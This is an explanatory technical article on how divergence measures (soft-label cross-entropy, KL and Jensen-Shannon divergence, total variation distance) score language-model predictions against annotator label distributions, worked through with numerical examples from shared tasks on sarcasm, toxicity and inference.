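# Divergence measures for comparing model predictions with annotator label distributions

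## Annotator label distributions and model predictions of them

Many datasets for training and testing language models consist of short texts labeled by human annotators, who might mark a comment as toxic or not, a reply as sarcastic or not, or a patient's message as more or less urgent. Dataset builders usually ask several annotators about each item, and the annotators often disagree. The older practice is to keep only the most common label, but a newer one is to keep the full distribution of labels and test how well a model predicts it. This requires a score that compares two distributions. Five are in common use: soft-label cross-entropy, Kullback-Leibler divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation distance and, for labels that form a scale, Wasserstein distance. These scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so it matters what distributions they compare.

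### From individual labels to a reference distribution

In one item of an English sarcasm dataset, Steve says "hi!" to someone who walks into the room, and the person answers "hi". Four annotators rated the sarcasm of the answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely), and gave 1, 3, 1 and 2. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, print the item in their account of a shared task, a competition in which teams make predictions for the same data. Two of the four annotators chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so the shares for the six ratings are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. These shares are the item's *reference distribution*, or soft label, with the symbol p. For a label i that nᵢ of n annotators chose,

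pᵢ = nᵢ / n.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) treat such shares as estimates of the probability that a wider population would choose each label. They assume that these probabilities are fixed and that the annotators are drawn independently from that population. Four annotators give a coarse estimate, since every share has to be a multiple of a quarter.

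An *empty category* is a label with no share of a distribution. A category may be empty in the reference, in the model's prediction or in both, and the scores treat these cases differently. In the reference for the sarcasm item, ratings 4, 5 and 6 are empty, but this is weak evidence that nobody would choose them. With four annotators and six possible ratings, at least two ratings had to be empty. Even if one person in ten would rate the answer a 4, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four annotators would.

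Researchers differ on whether to keep the zeros. *VoxEmo* (2026), a benchmark for emotion in speech, keeps them. It divides each label's votes by the total, so one vote for neutral, two for angry, two for sad and none for happy become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. *Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues, 2021) instead derives its soft labels with a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one, so that no label has a share of zero.

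Labels also differ in whether they have an order. *Nominal* labels have no order, such as those in natural language inference, where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Ordinal* labels lie along a scale, as the sarcasm ratings do. Suppose one model moves the quarter of annotators who chose rating 3 to rating 4, and another moves them to rating 6. The second error is worse, but a measure for nominal labels gives both models the same score.

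*Entropy* condenses the amount of disagreement into one number:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where an empty category contributes nothing. With natural logarithms the sarcasm item has an entropy of 1.04. A unanimous item has 0, and an even spread over six ratings has log 6, or 1.79. Entropy takes no account of which labels hold the shares. If half the annotators had chosen 6 and a quarter each 5 and 4, the result would again be 1.04, so a model can match the annotators' entropy exactly and have every single share wrong.

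### Disagreement and the majority label

Some disagreement is error: an annotator misreads the text or clicks too fast. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) tried to remove such errors in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They collected 100 labels per inference item, made every annotator first pass a test of easy questions, and kept mixing in questions with a near-unanimous known answer. Annotators whose accuracy on those questions fell below 75% could not continue. Large disagreements remained. For example, one item pairs a sentence about a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute with the statement that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators answered that the statement follows, and fifty that it may or may not be true. Careful annotators can give either answer because the sentence leaves open whether gliding under a parachute counts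 as falling to safety.

Asking annotators for reasons also helps to separate mistakes from real differences in interpretation. For one of the datasets that Leonardelli and colleagues describe, four annotators explained their labels on 500 inference items and then, in a second round, judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid. In another dataset from the same competition, annotators rated how closely one question paraphrases another on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" the four ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4. Their mean, 1.25, is more than two points from any of them.

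Such items are not rare. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), three to five annotators labelled each text from a list of 28 emotions. They all agreed on only 13.6% of texts, and on another 6.3% no two annotators shared a label. Agreement is naturally higher with two labels, but in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) still found that, on average, only 76% of annotators chose the more popular label for sarcasm, 75% for positive versus negative emotion and 83% for offensiveness.

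Accuracy against the majority label doesn't measure how closely a model's prediction matches the annotators' label distribution. On the sarcasm item, a model that predicts the annotators' shares exactly and a model that puts 100% on rating 1 both count as correct. The parachute item has no majority label, so this accuracy is undefined for it.

Calibration measures compare a model's confidence with how often it is right, but they do not solve the problem if "right" means agreeing with the majority of annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item on which annotators split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has zero calibration error on that item but misses the disagreement entirely. Baan and colleagues made the converse point with an idealised classifier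 that reproduces the annotators' label shares on every item. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever annotators disagree, and the calibration measure counts the gap as error. On inference data, this classifier had a calibration error of 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier, had 0.14 and so looked better.

### Three ways to obtain a predicted distribution

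The *predicted distribution* q is the model's counterpart to p, a distribution over the same labels. A conventional classifier produces q directly by computing a raw score zᵢ for each label and turning the scores into probabilities with a softmax, qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A large language model instead generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and researchers obtain a distribution over the labels from it in three ways.

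The way to get a model's predicted distribution q that takes the least computation is to read off its *label probabilities*. When a prompt asks for a label, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come first in the answer. Researchers keep the tokens that stand for labels and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If "1" has 0.60, "2" has 0.15, "3" has 0.05 and practically all the rest lies on words that are not labels, then q is about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06 for the first three ratings. Lee, An and Thorne (2023) applied this method to annotator labels in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* and ran into three limits. Some models did not provide probabilities, the commercial service they used returned at most the five most probable tokens, and labels longer than one token needed extra processing.

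*Repeated sampling* works with any model. Researchers ask the model the same question many times and count its answers as they would count annotators' labels. Lee and colleagues drew 100 or more answers per item in their main comparisons, and Ni and colleagues drew ten. Drawing few answers can leave categories empty in the prediction. A label with a probability of 10% is missing from ten answers about 35% of the time. The temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also affects the predicted distribution. At a temperature of 1, single-token answers follow the model's own probabilities. At 0.7, which Ni and colleagues used for their conventional models, a split of 70 to 30 becomes roughly 77 to 23, apart from any sampling error.

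The remaining option is to ask the model to *state percentages*, such as the share of annotators who would call a comment hateful. The reply describes other people's labels and may differ from how the model itself labels. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target of 70% for answer A and 30% for answer B. GPT-4o returned A in all 200 calls when told to draw one answer per call, but wrote 0.70 and 0.30 when told to describe the distribution. Describing is the easier task here because the prompt contains the target.

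When the labels come from real annotators, the model has to infer the shares, and stated percentages still tend to do better. Ni and colleagues compared them with repeated sampling in 120 set-ups, on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot responses. The stated percentages were closer to the annotators' distributions in 92.5% of set-ups on randomly chosen items and in 98.3% on items with strong disagreement. But they were better at predicting the majority label only 28.3% of the time. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found a similar gap on opinion data in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), GPT-4's distance from the human answers was 0.229 with stated percentages and 0.550 with label probabilities. It was 0.278 with a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a row within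 one output.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models on behavioural science tasks, found exceptions among models specially trained on human behaviour, which tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second among all models on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of choosing sampling over label probabilities also varied by model. With the same style of prompt, switching from label probabilities to sampling raised the distance from annotators for Stable Vicuna from 0.328 to 0.504, but lowered it slightly for Flan-T5-XL, from 0.253 to 0.236. A score therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation method, so two papers that report different scores for the same model may both be right.

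### Overconfidence and training on human feedback

A predicted distribution shows *overconfidence* when it is more concentrated on its top label than the annotators' distribution is. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.90 to rating 1 for the sarcasm item and 0.02 to each of the other five ratings, but only half the annotators chose rating 1. The model correctly predicts the most common label, but its distribution has an entropy of 0.49, compared with 1.04 for the annotators' distribution.

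There is reason to expect this from models tuned on human feedback. People compare responses, a reward model learns their preferences, and training makes high-reward responses more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* how a slight majority among the raters can grow into a strong preference in the model. In the standard formulation, the ideal result of training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.2, they end at about 73% and 27% when β is 5, and the higher-reward answer exceeds 99% when β is 25. Training on majority labels also concentrates probability, because the loss is smallest when all the probability is on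 one label.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect on artificial targets like the 70/30 one. For the open model OLMo-2, the average distance between sampled answers and the target was 0.236 before tuning and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three successive tuning stages. A Mistral model showed a similar gap although its developers describe no human-feedback stage, so human feedback cannot be the whole cause. Tuning does not always increase the distance on real data. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that tuning moved OLMo-2 closer to the answers in one opinion survey and further from those in two others.

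### Per-item and pooled comparisons

With p and q in hand for every item, the usual procedure is to compute a score D for each item and then average over all N items:

(1/N) Σₖ D(pₖ, qₖ).

A pooled comparison reverses the order by first adding up the labels over the whole dataset, separately for annotators and model, and then comparing the two totals. The difference is easy to miss in a paper's methods section, but the two methods can give completely different results, as an example with two invented comments shows.

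| | Annotators: share "toxic" | Model: share "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Comment B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both pooled | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pooled totals match perfectly, and the model is badly wrong about both comments.

Pooling is useful for measuring how common a label is overall. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of Bengali social media comments that language models labelled hateful, 1.85%, with a share of 9.2% in a human reference. A gap of that size is good evidence that the models apply the label too rarely, but equal shares would not be evidence that they apply it to the right comments.

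Even a per-item average can hide how errors are distributed across items. Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa's predictions, which flattens the probabilities for all items by the same rule. The average distance between the predictions and the annotators' label distributions fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer had almost none, because the scaling also flattened predictions for items on which the annotators agreed and the model was rightly confident.

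## Soft-label cross-entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Soft-label cross-entropy depends on how much probability a model gave to the labels that the annotators chose. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, describe it as possibly the most widely used score of its kind. For one item, take the probability that the model gave to each annotator's label, take the negative logarithm, and average over the annotators. Annotators who chose the same label contribute the same term, so the average becomes a sum over labels:

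CE(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

For the sarcasm item, the overconfident model gave a probability of 0.90 to the rating two of the four annotators chose, and 0.02 to each of the ratings the other two chose. The negative logarithms are 0.105 and 3.912, and the average over the four annotators is 2.009. These are natural logarithms, which give results in *nats*. Fornaciari and colleagues use base-2 logarithms in their formulas, so their results are in *bits* and would be 1.44 times as large for the same predictions.

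Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, uses the ratio between the annotators' share and the model's probability:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the sum splits into two parts:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ = CE(p, q) − H(p).

Cross-entropy is therefore KL divergence plus the entropy of the reference distribution. For the sarcasm item, 2.009 = 0.969 + 1.040.

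KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the labels that annotators chose,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ).

Over those labels, the shares p sum to 1 and the probabilities q sum to at most 1, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The lowest possible cross-entropy for an item is therefore H(p), which is above zero whenever the annotators disagree.

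### The entropy offset

Cross-entropy can differ between two perfect predictions. In an example from Rizzi and colleagues, it is 0.69 for a model that predicts 50/50 when annotators split 50/50, and 0.33 for a model that predicts 90/10 when they split 90/10. They consider this a flaw because neither model made an error. KL divergence is zero for both predictions, so it doesn't have this flaw. Cross-entropy can even be lower, and so better, for a mediocre prediction on an easy item than for a perfect prediction on a contested one. Predicting 99/1 for the 90/10 item gives 0.47, compared with 0.69 for the perfect 50/50 prediction.

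None of this affects the ranking of models on a fixed set of items. Averaging over N items gives

(1/N) Σₖ CE(pₖ, qₖ) = (1/N) Σₖ KL(pₖ‖qₖ) + (1/N) Σₖ H(pₖ),

and the last term contains only the annotators' labels, so it is the same for every model. The two scores rank the models identically, and the gap between any two models is the same number of nats. Percentage improvements do differ. If a model's prediction for the 90/10 item changes from 99/1 to 81/19, its cross-entropy falls by 24% and its KL divergence by 79%, though the drop is 0.114 nats in both cases.

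The equivalence also requires that every model answer the same items. If one model refuses to label the most contested comments and the evaluation code leaves them out, the remaining items have lower average entropy, so the model's cross-entropy falls even though its predictions are no better.

Comparing cross-entropy across datasets runs into the same problem. In 2023, an earlier edition of the competition that supplied the sarcasm item used cross-entropy as the main score on four datasets of two-label items. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie et al., 2023) warns that these scores are not directly comparable between datasets, because the annotators' entropy differs. For example, the best entries scored 0.469 on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that three annotators labelled for sexism, and 0.472 on MD-Agreement, a set of English tweets that five annotators labelled for offensiveness.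 The models appear to have done equally well on both, but the difference in entropy may make this comparison misleading.

However, a perfect model would not have scored the same on both datasets. All three annotators agreed on 65% of ArMIS items, and the rest must be two-to-one splits, each with an entropy of 0.637, so the average entropy is about 0.22. On MD-Agreement, the annotators were unanimous on only 42% of items, and the rest divide about equally between three-to-two and four-to-one splits, so the average is about 0.34. Subtracting these averages from the scores leaves a KL divergence of roughly 0.25 for the best ArMIS entries and 0.13 for the best MD-Agreement entries. These figures are approximate because the agreement rates cover the whole datasets and the scores cover only the test items, but the best models seem to have come much closer to the annotators on MD-Agreement.

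### Overconfidence

Suppose 90% of annotators call a comment harmless and 10% call it toxic. One model predicts 99% and 1%, and another predicts 81% and 19%. Both are wrong by nine percentage points on each label. Their KL divergences are

0.9 log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

for the overconfident model and

0.9 log(0.9/0.81) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.19) = 0.095 − 0.064 = 0.031

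for the underconfident one. The overconfident error costs almost five times as much. Nine points are a small change to a share of 90% but a large change to a share of 10%, and the logarithm responds to the ratio. The overconfident model understates the minority's share by a factor of ten, while the underconfident model overstates it by a factor of about two.

The difference shrinks when annotators are closer to an even split. With a 60/40 reference, an overconfident prediction of 69/31 gives a KL divergence of 0.018, and an underconfident prediction of 51/49 gives 0.016.

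Each further tenfold cut in the predicted probability of the minority label adds about 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23, to the KL divergence for the 90/10 item. The divergence is 0.367 for a prediction of 99.9/0.1 and 0.596 for 99.99/0.01, and it has no upper limit. The penalty for underconfidence is limited, because a model that divides its probability evenly over K labels always has a cross-entropy of log K, whatever the annotators chose. Its KL divergence therefore can't exceed log K. For the 90/10 item, an even prediction gives a KL divergence of 0.368, almost the same as 99.9/0.1. A model with uncertain predictions can therefore cap its penalty by spreading its probability evenly.

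### Empty categories

If no annotator chose a label, its term in either formula is zero, whatever probability the model gave it. That probability still raises both measures indirectly, because it leaves less for the labels that annotators did choose. In the sarcasm item, the overconfident model put 0.02 on each of ratings 4, 5 and 6, which nobody chose. Moving this combined 0.06 to ratings 2 and 3 would lower the cross-entropy from 2.009 to 1.551.

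The indirect penalty for putting a total probability s on unchosen labels is a KL divergence of −log(1 − s) if the model's other probabilities are in the same proportions as the annotators' shares. This is 0.105 when s is 10% and 0.693 when s is 50%. It doesn't depend on which unchosen labels receive the probability, so the model would get the same score if it moved all 0.06 to rating 6, the furthest from anything the annotators chose.

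If some annotators chose a label to which the model assigned zero probability, that label's term is −pᵢ log 0, which is infinite. One item with such a label makes the average over the whole dataset infinite, even in a dataset of ten thousand items.

Two of the methods for getting a distribution from a language model often produce predictions of zero. When a model states percentages, it can write 0%. When researchers sample only a few answers, a less likely label may not appear, so the score can be infinite even though the model would have given that label in a larger sample.

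A conventional classifier has fewer problems, because a softmax never gives an exact zero on paper. A computer, however, rounds extremely small probabilities down to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a label's raw score is more than about 104 below the highest one. The code can avoid the rounding by calculating the logarithm directly from the raw scores:

log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

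A reply in *How to use Soft-label for Cross-Entropy loss?*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, recommends computing log-probabilities with the library's own function because it is numerically more stable than a softmax followed by a logarithm. The penalty can still be enormous, but it is finite and needs no arbitrary constant. The method needs the model's raw scores, so it doesn't help with sampled answers or stated percentages.

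A label can have zero probability in both distributions, which gives 0 × log 0. By convention this counts as zero, since x log x approaches zero as x does. But a computer that multiplies zero by minus infinity returns "not a number", and any average that includes this value is also "not a number". The code therefore has to skip such labels or replace the zeros beforehand.

### Clipping, smoothing and renormalising

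*Clipping* replaces a zero with a small positive number, the clipping constant. This makes the score finite, but its size depends on the constant. In the examples of Rizzi and colleagues, a model that gives all its probability to one of two labels has a cross-entropy of 8.29 if 30% of annotators chose the other label, and 2.76 if 10% did. Both numbers match a clipping constant of 10⁻¹², which the paper doesn't state. With 10⁻⁷, the first would be 4.84.

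*Additive smoothing* adds a constant α to every label's probability and divides by the new total, which gives (qᵢ + α) / (1 + Kα) for K labels. With sampled answers, researchers can add the constant to the counts instead. The table compares these treatments for an item on which annotators split 70/30 and a model gave the majority label in all ten sampled answers.

| Treatment of the zero | Probability of the missed label | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
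|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Clip at 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 8.29 | 7.68 |
| Clip at 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 4.84 | 4.22 |
| Add 0.01 to each probability | 0.0098 | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| Add 1 to each count | 0.083 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

The same ten answers can get a KL divergence of 0.20 or 7.68, depending on the smoothing. Rizzi and colleagues note that the smoothing method strongly affects the range of cross-entropy scores. The choice of clipping constant can also reverse a ranking. Suppose annotators split 70/30 on each of 20 items. Model A matches them exactly on 19 items and puts 100% on the majority label for the twentieth. Model B predicts 30/70 for every item, so its top label is wrong every time. Model B has an average KL divergence of 0.339 with either of the two constants compared here. Model A averages 0.384 with a constant of 10⁻¹², which ranks it second, and 0.211 with 10⁻⁷, which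 ranks it first.

There is a good argument for adding to the counts when answers are sampled. Zero out of ten answers is only weak evidence that a model would never give a label, and this method takes the number of answers into account. With 100 answers instead of ten, the missed label would get a probability of 1/102, or about 0.01. But smoothing changes every prediction, including correct ones. If ten answers split 7 to 3, exactly like the annotators, smoothing changes the split to 67/33 and raises the KL divergence from zero, though only to 0.003.

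Clipping doesn't change the other probabilities, so the total ends up slightly above 1. This doesn't matter when the clipping constant is 10⁻¹², but a larger constant can produce impossible results. If 99 of 100 annotators chose one label and a model gives it a probability of 1, clipping at 0.01 makes the model's probabilities 1 and 0.01. The calculated KL divergence is then about −0.01, lower than the 0 for a perfect match. Dividing all the probabilities by their total, called *renormalising*, corrects this.

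Renormalising can't replace clipping, because a probability of zero divided by any total is still zero. Dropping the label the model gave zero probability and renormalising the rest is worse. For the 70/30 item, both distributions would become 100% on the majority label, so the KL divergence would be zero even though the model predicted no disagreement.

Some researchers instead remove the zeros from the reference. The softmax that Fornaciari and colleagues use for their soft labels has this effect, but it can change the reference substantially. Applied to the shares in the sarcasm item, a softmax would put about 42% of the reference on the three ratings that nobody chose. A model that predicted the annotators' actual shares would then have an infinite cross-entropy, because it would assign those ratings zero probability.

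Published evaluation code doesn't always make these choices easy to see. PerMetrics, a Python library of evaluation measures, accepts soft labels and uses a small constant to avoid the logarithm of zero. Its documentation gives the range of cross-entropy as zero to infinity, but with soft labels the best possible score is the entropy of the reference (0.611 for a 70/30 item), and with a fixed constant the worst possible score is finite.

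The 2023 competition included a baseline that put all its probability on the dataset's most common label for every item. Annotators sometimes chose the other label, so without clipping the baseline's score would have been infinite. Leonardelli and colleagues report 8.908 on ArMIS and 7.385 on MD-Agreement, so the evaluation code must have replaced the zeros with a small constant, but their description of the scoring doesn't give its value. According to the competition's web page, CodaLab's *Task11 @SemEval2023*, entrants had a starting kit with code for evaluating their predictions. The baseline's whole score comes from the labels it missed, so changing the constant from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, for example, would cut the score by 42%.

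### KL divergence from prediction to reference

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse direction weights each log ratio by the model's probability instead of the annotators' share:

KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ).

A label the model gave zero probability now adds nothing directly to the score, even if many annotators chose it. The score is infinite if the model gave any probability to a label that no annotator chose. The two directions compare as follows for the comment that 90% of annotators called harmless.

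| Prediction | Reference to prediction | Prediction to reference |
|---|---|---|
| 81/19 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.105 |

The reverse divergence, KL(model ‖ annotators), is only 0.105 when annotators split 90/10 and the model ignores the minority label completely. However, it is infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that no annotator chose. For example, if annotators split 70/30 between two of three labels and a model predicts 60%, 30% and 10%, the usual divergence, KL(annotators ‖ model), is 0.108, while the reverse is infinite.

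Reverse KL divergence is a poor fit for small groups of annotators. With only four annotators, some of the six sarcasm ratings always receive no votes, but a classifier with a softmax gives those ratings some probability. Its reverse KL divergence is therefore infinite on every item unless the code clips the reference distribution. Even with clipping, the measure would heavily penalise the model for giving probability to ratings that a fifth annotator might well have chosen.

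Reversing the direction also breaks the equivalence with cross-entropy. Swapping p and q in the cross-entropy formula gives −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which differs from the reverse KL divergence by the entropy of the model's prediction q, and this entropy varies between models. The swapped cross-entropy is lowest when a model assigns all probability to the annotators' top label. For a 70/30 item, it is 0.357 for a prediction of 100/0 and 0.611 for a prediction of 70/30. A programmer who passes the two distributions to a function in the wrong order can therefore reward overconfidence.

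Fornaciari and colleagues tried both directions of KL divergence for training. Their models learned an ordinary labelling task and, as a side task, predicted the annotators' soft labels. The researchers expected the reverse direction to work better because it encourages narrower predictions. That expectation agrees with the formula, but they explained it by a penalty for leaving out labels that annotators chose, which is a property of the usual direction. On a word-stem task, accuracy was 77.1% with reverse KL divergence, 75.6% with the usual direction and 75.3% with cross-entropy. On each of two part-of-speech tagging tests, the three differed by at most 0.4 points.

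The usual KL divergence and cross-entropy should train a model the same way, because the entropy of the reference doesn't depend on the model. Any gap between their results must come from chance or implementation details. In a second experiment, on word stems, their results differed by 1.2 points, and KL divergence in the reverse direction scored 3.1 points higher than the better of the two. This suggests a real advantage on that task, though Fornaciari and colleagues say the differences between the three were not significant. The experiments measured accuracy against a single correct label, so they can't show which direction is better for scoring predicted label distributions.

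### The case for and against the logarithmic penalty

The main argument for a logarithmic penalty is that a model should not treat a label as impossible when people do give it. Suppose three in ten nurses would mark a patient's message as urgent. A model that predicts 5% underestimates that share, but a clinic can still see from the prediction that some nurses might disagree. If the model predicts 0%, a clinic relying on it would have no reason to ask anyone to check the message.

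Cross-entropy also has a statistical justification. If the annotators chose their labels independently with the model's probabilities, the chance of getting exactly their labels would be the product of the probabilities the model assigns to those labels. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of this product, divided by the number of annotators. If the model assigns zero probability to any label an annotator chose, the product is zero and the score is infinite, which means the labels could not have occurred if the model were right. Cross-entropy is also a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true distribution.

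This argument is weaker when a recorded zero does not match the model's actual probability. A zero from ten sampled answers may be due to the small sample, and a stated 0% may be a rounded 0.4%. The size of the penalty then depends on the clipping constant the researcher chose.

The main argument against the logarithmic penalty is that a few items can dominate the average. With a clipping constant of 10⁻¹², giving zero probability to a label that 30% of annotators chose adds as much KL divergence as 53 overconfident predictions of 99/1 on items where annotators split 90/10. The problem is worse when each item has few annotators, because each annotator accounts for a large share of the item's labels. With three annotators per item, the smallest share a model can miss is a third, which adds 9.2 to that item's cross-entropy with the same constant.

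The ArMIS results show how strongly confidence can affect the ranking. The team Nitrogen_pump and the majority-label baseline had the same F1, which measures how well a model's top labels match the majority labels. Their F1 of 41.676 was the lowest for that dataset, and the identical scores suggest that both always had the same label on top. But Nitrogen_pump had a cross-entropy of 0.688, close to the 0.693 that a model gets by predicting 50/50 for everything, while the baseline had 8.908. Another team, babysong, matched the majority labels much better, with an F1 of 59.4, but came last with a cross-entropy of 11.595.

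This ranking is defensible for a system that has to convey uncertainty, since babysong's confident errors could mislead users. But the ranking barely reflects babysong's better top labels. Nitrogen_pump's score also isn't evidence that its model could tell contested tweets from clear ones, since an entry that predicted 50/50 for every tweet would have scored nearly as well.

Training can produce the same kind of general caution. *Label smoothing* moves a fixed amount of probability from the majority label to the other labels on every training item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* compares it with training on annotators' soft labels, using inference items with three labels. The correlation between model uncertainty and annotator disagreement was between 0.45 and 0.49 for five strengths of label smoothing, and 0.643 for soft labels. Smoothed models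 spread their probability on clear items as well as ambiguous ones, which protects them from the largest logarithmic penalties but makes them less useful for finding the items on which people disagree.

For the competition's 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues moved beyond cross-entropy and tested other measures.

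## Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance

Total variation distance (TV) contains no logarithm, so a probability of zero causes it no trouble. For each label, take the difference between the annotators' share and the model's probability, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

For the sarcasm item, the overconfident model is 0.40 too high on rating 1, 0.23 too low on each of ratings 2 and 3, and 0.02 too high on each of the three ratings that nobody chose. The differences add up to 0.92, so TV is 0.46.

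TV halves the sum because any probability a model wrongly adds to one label is missing from another, so the full sum counts it twice. The result is the share of labels that would have to change for the two distributions to match. If 100 people had labelled the sarcasm item in the annotators' proportions, 46 of them would have to switch ratings to reproduce the model's prediction. TV is also the largest gap between the model and the annotators in the probability of any group of labels. For example, half the annotators chose rating 2 or 3, and the model gave those ratings a combined 4%, again a gap of 0.46.

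Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) keeps the logarithm but compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, instead of comparing them with each other:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The midpoint for the sarcasm item has 0.70 on rating 1, 0.135 on each of ratings 2 and 3, and 0.01 on each of the others. The KL divergence from this midpoint is 0.140 for the annotators and 0.191 for the model, so JSD is 0.166 nats. In *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions*, Corander, Remes and Koski (2021) trace the measure to 1969 work by Sibson, who called it the information radius.

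dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for a Python library, explains the measure with two urns of coloured balls. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, and JSD is the information that the ball's colour gives about which urn it came from. Here the urns are the annotators and the model, and the colours are the labels. If the two distributions are identical, a label gives no information about its source. If they have no label in common, a single label settles the question, and JSD is one bit.

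### Overconfidence

The comment that 90% of annotators called harmless and 10% called toxic shows how the measures differ. JSD is in nats in this table.

| Prediction | KL divergence | JSD | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.368 | 0.102 | 0.40 |
| 81/19 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 90/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 0.144 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.099 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.10 |

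TV is the same for the 99/1 and 81/19 predictions because both differ from the annotators' 90/10 split by nine points. JSD is 2.7 times as high for the overconfident 99/1 prediction as for 81/19, while KL divergence is 4.7 times as high. The difference is smaller under JSD because it compares both distributions with their midpoint. The overconfident model's 1% is only a tenth of the annotators' 10%, but the midpoint's 5.5% is more than half of it, so the ratio inside the logarithm is much less extreme.

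JSD is symmetric, so a model that predicts 90/10 when annotators split 99/1 also gets 0.022, even though that model is underconfident. JSD weights errors more heavily when either distribution is close to certainty, rather than penalizing overconfidence as such. For a given reference, an overconfident prediction is closer to certainty than an underconfident one, so it gets a higher JSD for an error of the same size. Symmetry also means that passing the two distributions to a function in the wrong order does not change the result.

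Rizzi and colleagues object to JSD's uneven penalty. In one of their examples, annotators split 90/10 and the predictions are 100/0 and 70/30. JSD is 0.036 for the first and 0.032 for the second, so the prediction that is off by ten points scores worse than the one that is off by twenty. TV is 0.10 for the first and 0.20 for the second. They call the JSD result unfair, but whether it is depends on the purpose. TV is the better guide if a moderator wants to know how many people would call a comment toxic. If the moderator is looking for comments that people disagree about, the 70/30 prediction is more useful because it shows some disagreement, while the 100/0 prediction shows none.

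An even prediction scores poorly on both measures here. JSD is three times as high for 50/50 as for 99.9/0.1, and TV is four times as high. Spreading probability evenly therefore doesn't protect a model as it does with KL divergence.

### Empty categories

Suppose a share a of the annotators chose a label to which the model gave zero probability. The midpoint for that label is a/2, so its term in JSD is

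½ a log(a / (a/2)) = ½ a log 2,

which is exactly a/2 in bits. The label's term in TV is also a/2. Both terms are the same if the model gave a probability of a to a label that no annotator chose.

Neither p nor q can be more than twice their midpoint m, so neither log(p/m) nor log(q/m) can exceed log 2. JSD therefore can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, even when the model is confidently wrong. It also doesn't restrict where p or q can be zero, which Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, presented as a difference from KL divergence.

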